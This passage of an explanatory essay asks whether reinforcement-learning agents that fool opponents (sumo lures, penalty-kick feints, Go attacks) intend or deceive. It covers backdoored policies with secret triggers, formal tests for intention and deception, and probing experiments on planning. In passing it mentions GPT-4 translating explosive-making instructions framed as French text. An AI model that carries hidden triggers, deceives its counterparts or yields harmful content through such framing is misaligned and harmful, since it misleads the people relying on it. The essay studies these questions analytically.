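Retraining has had mixed results. It failed against the attacks in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which involve several attackers at once. In the paper's tests, PATROL, a defence based on game theory, worked only with one attacker and one victim in a zero-sum game, and only when the defender had prior knowledge. Training against a large and varied population should help, but Karthikeyan and Pant note that it takes more computing time and that the benefit shrinks as the population grows.

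The quality of the opponent also matters. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid movement to withstand attacks, warns that an attacker trained to minimise the robot's reward may stop improving, so that the robot overfits to a weak opponent. The paper's own attacker is rewarded specifically for causing safety failures.

A different problem arises in games that are not zero-sum, where an attacker can hurt its victim by ruining the game for both. In 2017 Sumo, for example, an attacker rewarded only for lowering the victim's score could aim for draws, which hurt both sides. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that prevents such self-sabotage. The method still found a serious weakness in a policy trained by self-play for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The policy scored 240 points with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the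 partner the method produced.

In related work, someone deliberately plants a backdoor in the victim, so that it switches to a policy designed to fail when its opponent performs a secret trigger movement. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a defence against such backdoors in three of the 2017 games, Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. To a spectator, the attack would look much like the 2019 experiments, with one agent gesturing and the other collapsing, but here a programmer arranged both behaviours.

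### The same weakness in Go

In 2020 Gleave suspected that programs that look several moves ahead would be much harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attackers won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat the attackers. The main attack lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It also works against other Go programs, and human experts can learn to use it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, including nine rounds of attack and retraining, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

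Unlike the sprawling blocker, the Go attackers search ahead when choosing a move, using the victim's own network to predict its replies. This bears on intent because their choices depend partly on a forecast of the opponent's reaction. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained won 81 per cent of its games against the most thoroughly retrained victim, but only 13 per cent when it played without this search. Some of that drop must come from losing the ability to look ahead at all, rather than from losing the forecast of the victim's mistakes in particular.

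## Whether the agents anticipate, plan or mean to mislead

The Go attackers forecast their victim's replies using a search that programmers gave them. Bansal and colleagues' fighters and kickers have no such search, so if they forecast anything, they must do it with network weights learned in training.

A kicker means its sway as a feint, in the sense of represented intention, only if it sways because it expects the sway to change where the goalkeeper goes. Such a kicker should shoot without swaying if the goalkeeper is already heading the wrong way. This is easy to test, and several formal definitions of intention use the same idea.

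### Would the agent still do it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with an agent that has beliefs about what its actions may cause and a utility for each way things could turn out. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something, O, by doing a if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as a would leave it)

EU is expected utility, and the maximum is taken over a chosen set of alternative actions a′. If O were guaranteed to turn out as it would under a, some other action would be at least as good as a, so O was a reason for doing a. To exclude side effects, O must belong to the smallest set of things for which this holds.

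Suppose a sumo agent wins 70 per cent of the time if it steps aside at the edge, because its charging opponent runs out of the ring, and 40 per cent if it braces. With 1000 points for a win and −1000 for a loss, stepping aside is worth 400 and bracing −200. Suppose instead that the opponent leaves the ring in the same 70 per cent of matches even when the agent braces. Bracing is worth at least 400, and the agent no longer has a reason to step aside. By this definition, the agent that stepped aside intended to affect whether its opponent left the ring.

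The definition also covers mixed motives. If the agent lost 300 points in every collision, bracing would be worth only about 100 points even with the charger's exit guaranteed, so the agent would still step aside. It would lose its reason to step aside only if the simulator also removed the collision, so getting the charger out and avoiding the collision both count as reasons. An agent that steps aside to avoid a collision may therefore also intend to get its opponent out.

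But the answer depends on which part of the opponent's behaviour stays fixed. Suppose the charger drives at the same spot whatever the agent does. Stepping aside still wins and bracing still gets the agent hit, so the agent has as much reason to step aside as before. It intends the charger to exit without intending to change what the charger does.

A kicker's sway, if meant as a feint, is intended to influence the goalkeeper's movement, whereas a sidestep can work even against an opponent that ignores it. If the goalkeeper is going to dive left regardless, a kicker that wants to shoot right gains nothing by swaying first. With an 80 per cent chance of scoring, it would gain about 109 points by shooting 40 steps sooner, because the discount factor reduces the value of later rewards.

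According to Quartz, the sumo agent lured its opponent to the edge and deceived it into lunging. That would be a stronger case, because an agent that only exploits a lunge that is coming anyway has no need to provoke it. But either way the agent has to stand near the edge for the lunge to carry the opponent out, so waiting there is poor evidence of a lure. A pause or half-turn that regularly sets off the charge would be better evidence.

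Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention, as they define it, depends on how someone models the situation. In one of their examples, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits and kills a man and stops before reaching five others. The person intends the hit but not the death if the model treats them as separate events, but intends the death too if the model has a single variable for both. Two researchers could likewise disagree about the sumo agent because only one of them models "the charger misjudges" as a separate event.

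### Intention without access to the agent's beliefs

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition and correct it. Their condition for a policy π is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with O fixed as π would leave it, but only in settings W)

A setting is one way the chance events could turn out, and W must again be as small as possible. The restriction matters because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that the agent intends to bring about the best outcome it considers possible. Suppose some chargers blunder out of the ring in the first second, whatever the agent does. Discounting makes an early win worth more, so under the older definition the agent intends this lucky exit and not the later one that its sidestep causes. With the restriction, the agent intends the charger's exit only in matches where the sidestep causes it.

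Checking either inequality requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody knows for the 2017 networks. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and watch whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the outcome counts as intended. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their first definition if the system always chooses an optimal policy, however the researchers alter its world, and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

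Researchers have applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. The two agents would have looked the same in levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

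In sumo, researchers could run the test in two ways. They could retrain the agent in a ring where chargers always go over the edge. If the sidestep disappeared, training must have kept it because of the exit, but that wouldn't show that the trained agent forecasts anything. Or they could freeze the policy and start matches with the charger already toppling over the edge. If the agent still stepped aside, it would resemble the first CoinRun agent. If it stayed where it was, it would at least be responding to the charger's fall, though it could do so through a learned habit for each situation.

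The behavioural test can also give false positives. Ward and colleagues describe a case in which the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The unfamiliar sight of a charger being dragged out of the ring could disrupt a sumo policy in the same way. The 2017 agents are also far from optimal in altered worlds (the runner falls over near a sprawling blocker, for example), so the proof doesn't apply to them.

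### A false belief in the goalkeeper

An agent can intend to change its opponent's behaviour without deceiving it, for instance by shoving it. Deception also requires a false belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had set out in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. For a deceiver S, a target T and a proposition φ, it is

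S deceives T about φ = (S intends T's decision) and (T believes φ) and (φ is false) and (S does not believe φ)

An agent believes φ, in the sense used here, if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The main example is a war game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In the equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S that defends scores 2, while one that retreats scores 1 because T attacks. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and score 3, so it defends in order to influence T. T treats S as strong when it is weak, so S deceives T.

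S does not need to think about T's mind in this example. The conditions on intention and belief concern only what each player would do if something changed, and the remaining condition is that S is in fact weak.

For the kicker, φ could be "the shot is going left". Researchers could record how the goalkeeper moves when it has clear evidence that a shot is going left or right, and compare this with how it moves after a sway. If it responds to the sway as it does to a real shot to the left, and the shot then goes right, it had a false belief in this sense. If the kicker also stops swaying when the goalkeeper's movement is guaranteed, there is a good case that the sway is deceptive.

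The sidestep at the edge fits this definition of deception less well. The charger wrongly acts as though the agent will still be there, but it may have been charging at that spot anyway. If the agent only exploits this mistake, it doesn't intend the charger's decision and so doesn't deceive it. Masking the charger just before the step would show whether the step influences it. If a masked charger goes over the edge just as often, momentum or a fixed routine is enough to explain its exit.

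Sahbane and colleagues could check for deception exhaustively because their games have only one round and a handful of settings. They note that an exhaustive check may become intractable in realistic problems and suggest sampling the settings instead. A sumo match would need sampling because it has hundreds of steps and continuously varying torques.

### Definitions that require only the effect

Biologists have long studied misleading signals without asking what the sender has in mind. A harmless hoverfly's wasp-like stripes, for example, keep birds away without any planning by the hoverfly. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, adapts this approach. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with what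 the sender believes.

The survey's definition would cover a kicker whose sway makes the goalkeeper dive the wrong way, but it wouldn't obviously cover the sprawling blocker that makes a runner fall over, because falling over isn't a rational response to any belief about the blocker. The definition is therefore narrower than functional deception as used here, which requires only that the opponent react wrongly. It also still refers to the sender's belief, which is awkward for an account meant to avoid questions about the sender's mind.

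Chen and colleagues suggest separating deception from error by looking for signals that become more likely when they are more useful, recur in similar situations, and affect the receiver in controlled tests. All three are measurable in the penalty shoot-out. But in their short entry on feints, they write that successful feinting requires strategic foresight and a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology. The kicker in the simple game is a counterexample, since chance variation is enough for it to learn to feint.

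The best argument for defining a feint by its effect alone is that training selects for the effect. Reward depends on where the goalkeeper goes and whether the ball goes in. Two networks that produce the same movements get the same reward, even if only one of them forecasts the goalkeeper's response. A goalkeeper's coach would also care mainly about how often the sway works.

Two kickers that play identically against one goalkeeper may play differently against another. Suppose a new goalkeeper always dives away from the kicker's sway. A kicker that forecasts the goalkeeper's movement, and can update the forecast from what it observes, could switch within a few attempts to shooting toward the side it sways to. A kicker with a fixed habit would keep feinting until retraining changed it. The strongest reason to care whether an agent represents an intention is that this affects what the agent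 will do in untested situations.

Animal behaviour researchers have argued over the same distinction. In the 1980s Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected reports of primates using ordinary actions to mislead others, which they called tactical deception. In one well-known case, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up food and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her off, and he ate the food.

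The young baboon may have expected his mother to misunderstand. Or he may have screamed once in real fear, found himself alone with the food, and learned to repeat it. Whiten and Byrne argued that many such reports, from experienced observers of different species, were hard to explain as coincidences. Critics, including the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, replied that collecting more anecdotes doesn't help if ordinary learning could explain each one. An experiment could vary whether the mother is within earshot, or whether she can see that nobody has touched him. Varying what the goalkeeper can observe would test the kicker in the same way.

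The sceptical explanation has stronger initial support for the 2017 agents than for baboons, because the way the agents learned is known. Policy-gradient training makes movements more probable when better results follow them, which is the process the sceptics propose. But such training could also produce a network that makes forecasts.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to ascribe intentions to an agent without first finding them inside it. He says we can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. A chess player facing a computer can hardly calculate its voltages or trace every line of its code, but can assume that it wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen. If this reliably predicts what the computer does, Dennett holds, it is legitimate to treat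 it as having beliefs and desires, and there may be no deeper fact about whether it has them.

On this view, a sumo agent that "wants" a charging opponent to go over the edge should step aside when the opponent is moving too fast to stop, and hold its ground otherwise. It should step aside late if the opponent can change direction, and not bother to step aside if the opponent is falling anyway. If it did all this with new opponents, it would be unreasonable to deny that it had this aim merely because its network consists of numbers.

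In You Shall Not Pass, the runner falls over in most games when the blocker lies on the ground. The intentional stance fails to predict this, because a runner that wants to cross and knows the blocker is lying down should win easily. Predicting the falls requires asking which inputs the network met in training, so an account of the runner's design predicts its behaviour better here than an account of its aims.

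Human observers tend to adopt the intentional stance well before they have tested it. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. Of the 34 people in the first group, who were asked to describe what happened, only one did so almost entirely in geometrical terms. Others described fights, chases and a bully. Observers are far more likely to tell such stories about a simulated humanoid, which has arms and legs and really is in a contest, so a sway that looks like an attempt to fool someone is weak evidence about the network that produced it.

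### Footballers whose actions depend on other players

Researchers can instead measure how much an agent's actions depend on the other players. Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind did this with teams of two in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021). Each player controlled 56 joint movements through a network with memory, and observed the other players' hands, feet and pelvis. A dummy kick could therefore in principle fool these players, but not the robot footballers, which received only their opponent's position and velocity.

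The players first learned human-like movements from motion capture, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches for 80 billion time steps, about six weeks. Their rewards depended on goals, moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, but not directly on passing or good positioning.

To measure what influenced a player, the researchers took a game situation, moved one object to a random place on the pitch, and compared the player's action probabilities before and after. The score for an object b is the average of

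KL(actions with b moved ‖ actions with b in its original place)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero if moving the object makes no difference.

| Stage of training | Ball's influence compared with a teammate's | Ball's influence compared with an opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| After about five hours | 40 times as large | 700 times as large |
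| At the end | Less than 5 times as large | 10 times as large |

These ratios exaggerate the change in behaviour. For a bell curve of fixed width, KL grows with the square of the shift, so a 700-fold gap would mean that moving the ball shifted the action about 26 times as far as moving an opponent did, and a tenfold gap would mean about three times as far. But the influence of the other players rose in absolute terms too. The footballers began by chasing the ball and came to take account of the other players.

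Taking account of an opponent's position requires much less than anticipating its reaction. A player that swerves around any nearby body would score highly on this measure even if it anticipated nothing. The researchers also took the measurement at the first step of a game, with the player's memory in a random state, so it can't show whether players use what an opponent did a moment earlier. To test whether a feint involves anticipation, an experiment would need to change how the opponent is going to respond without changing its current position.

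Liu and colleagues come closer to showing anticipation in a passing test. One player started deep in its own half with the ball, a teammate waited on the left or right wing, and two defenders stood in the middle. Early in training, the passer kicked towards the teammate's side less than half the time. By the end it did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it ignored the teammate. The players' value functions, which estimate future reward, also came to give higher estimates when the ball travelled towards the teammate, though the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.4. Value functions help to train the policy but don't choose the kick, so a good estimate from one doesn't prove that the policy acts on an estimate of future reward.

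### What the footballers' memory contained

The researchers then recorded the network's memory state during matches and trained simple classifiers to read facts about the game from it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the player's raw observations from five consecutive steps. If a fact is easier to read from the memory than from the observations, the network has probably done some computation to extract it.

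It was easier to read from the network's memory than from its input whether the player was closest to the ball, whether its teammate was, and whether the player was shooting. Whether the player was on the ground was equally easy to read from both. Whether a teammate had fallen was harder to read from the memory, so the network seems to have discarded some of that information, perhaps because it was of little use.

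The classifiers could also predict future events in the game from a player's memory state, and were more accurate for stronger players. This held among five players from one population, with Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) between 800 and 1250, and across populations trained by different methods. Liu and colleagues compare this result to findings that good human athletes are better at predicting how play will develop.

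Strong players' futures may simply be easier to predict, because they rarely fall and usually keep the ball, even if their networks do nothing special to forecast the next few seconds. A fairer comparison would give weak and strong players the same observations from recorded matches, then have the classifiers predict what happens next from each player's memory. A classifier can also find information that the network never uses. Showing that a player acts on a forecast requires changing the forecast and checking whether the player's behaviour changes with it.

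### Changing a plan inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. The fighters and kickers of 2017 are also model-free.

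The researchers count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that this agent might store a plan as a kind of map. For every square, the network would encode whether the player would step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction.

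The researchers tested the guess with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the network's activity for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum. A probe given only the 32 numbers at one position in the network predicted how the agent would later use the matching square far better than a probe given the same part of the board directly. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

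The agent also seemed to evaluate its routes. In some examples, which were chosen by eye, it first encoded a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to wait five moves before acting, its encoded plans became more accurate, which suggests that the network was improving them.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

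| Layer of the network | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, so a single successful redirection would mean little. But the probe vectors redirected the player in at least nine out of ten levels at every layer, so the activity that encodes the route evidently helps determine it.

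The researchers also tracked the agent over the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could decode its plans well. So a network can learn to represent and use its own future actions even when training rewards only success at the task. That training didn't specifically reward planning therefore doesn't show that the 2017 agents didn't plan.

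This method suits Sokoban much better than sumo, because the Sokoban board doesn't change unless the player moves, every push has a certain result, and the network has the same grid layout as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, and cite work by Jenner and others (2024) that found signs of look-ahead in an agent that plays chess, where an opponent responds to each move. But Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

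A similar experiment on the sumo agent could start by training a probe to predict, from the network's activity just before a sidestep, whether the charger will stop in time. The matches would have to include chargers that brake and chargers that don't, or the probe might only detect that the agent is about to step. Researchers would then add the vector for "the charger will stop" to the network's activity. If the agent no longer sidestepped, and random vectors of the same size didn't have that effect, that would be direct evidence that the network represents an intention. The main practical difficulty is that a disturbed humanoid may just fall over, whereas a disturbed Sokoban player takes a different path.

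### What the 2017 networks could represent

Bansal and colleagues report agents fooling opponents in only two games, Sumo and Kick and Defend, the two in which the agents' networks had memory. They report toppling, blocking and ducking, but no attempts to fool anyone, in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, where the networks had no memory. One would expect this if misleading an opponent requires keeping track of it over time.

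The pattern is weak evidence because there are only four games. Two reports assigned to different games at random would both fall on the memory games one time in six. More importantly, these two games also offer the most obvious opportunities for a lure or a feint, because a ring has an edge to run over and a goal has two sides to shoot at. The researchers used one kind of network per game in the final experiments, so nobody can separate the effect of the network from the effect of the game.

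Memory also isn't needed for every trick. A network without memory can learn to step left whenever an opponent is close and the edge is closer. It can't tell whether the opponent is charging fast or slowly, but a network with memory can do so from only two successive poses, well within the ten steps over which training could directly shape the memory.

Ten steps is half a second at the standard ant's rate of twenty actions a second, and less for a body that acts more often. This limit makes it hard for an agent to learn to remember earlier events, such as the goalkeeper being fooled by a sway three seconds ago. It doesn't prevent the network from forecasting events three seconds ahead, because training scores each action by results from the rest of the match.

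Size may be a tighter limit. The sumo and penalty agents' memory state has 128 numbers, while the Sokoban agent's three layers hold 6,144 in total and are updated three times for every move. But the sumo agent doesn't need a map of 64 squares, and a forecast of whether one charger will stop before the edge might take only a few numbers. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in agents that updated their memory only once per move, so a single update per step doesn't rule out planning.

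Training both kinds of network on all four games would separate the two explanations. If plain networks with the opponent's velocities added to their observations still learned the sidestep and the sway, memory would matter only as a way to estimate speed. If they didn't, and agents with memory began to feint in You Shall Not Pass, the evidence linking memory to misdirection would be much stronger. Bansal and colleagues did not claim that their agents could model an opponent's mind, and in their conclusion they list reasoning about other agents among the skills that future work might add.
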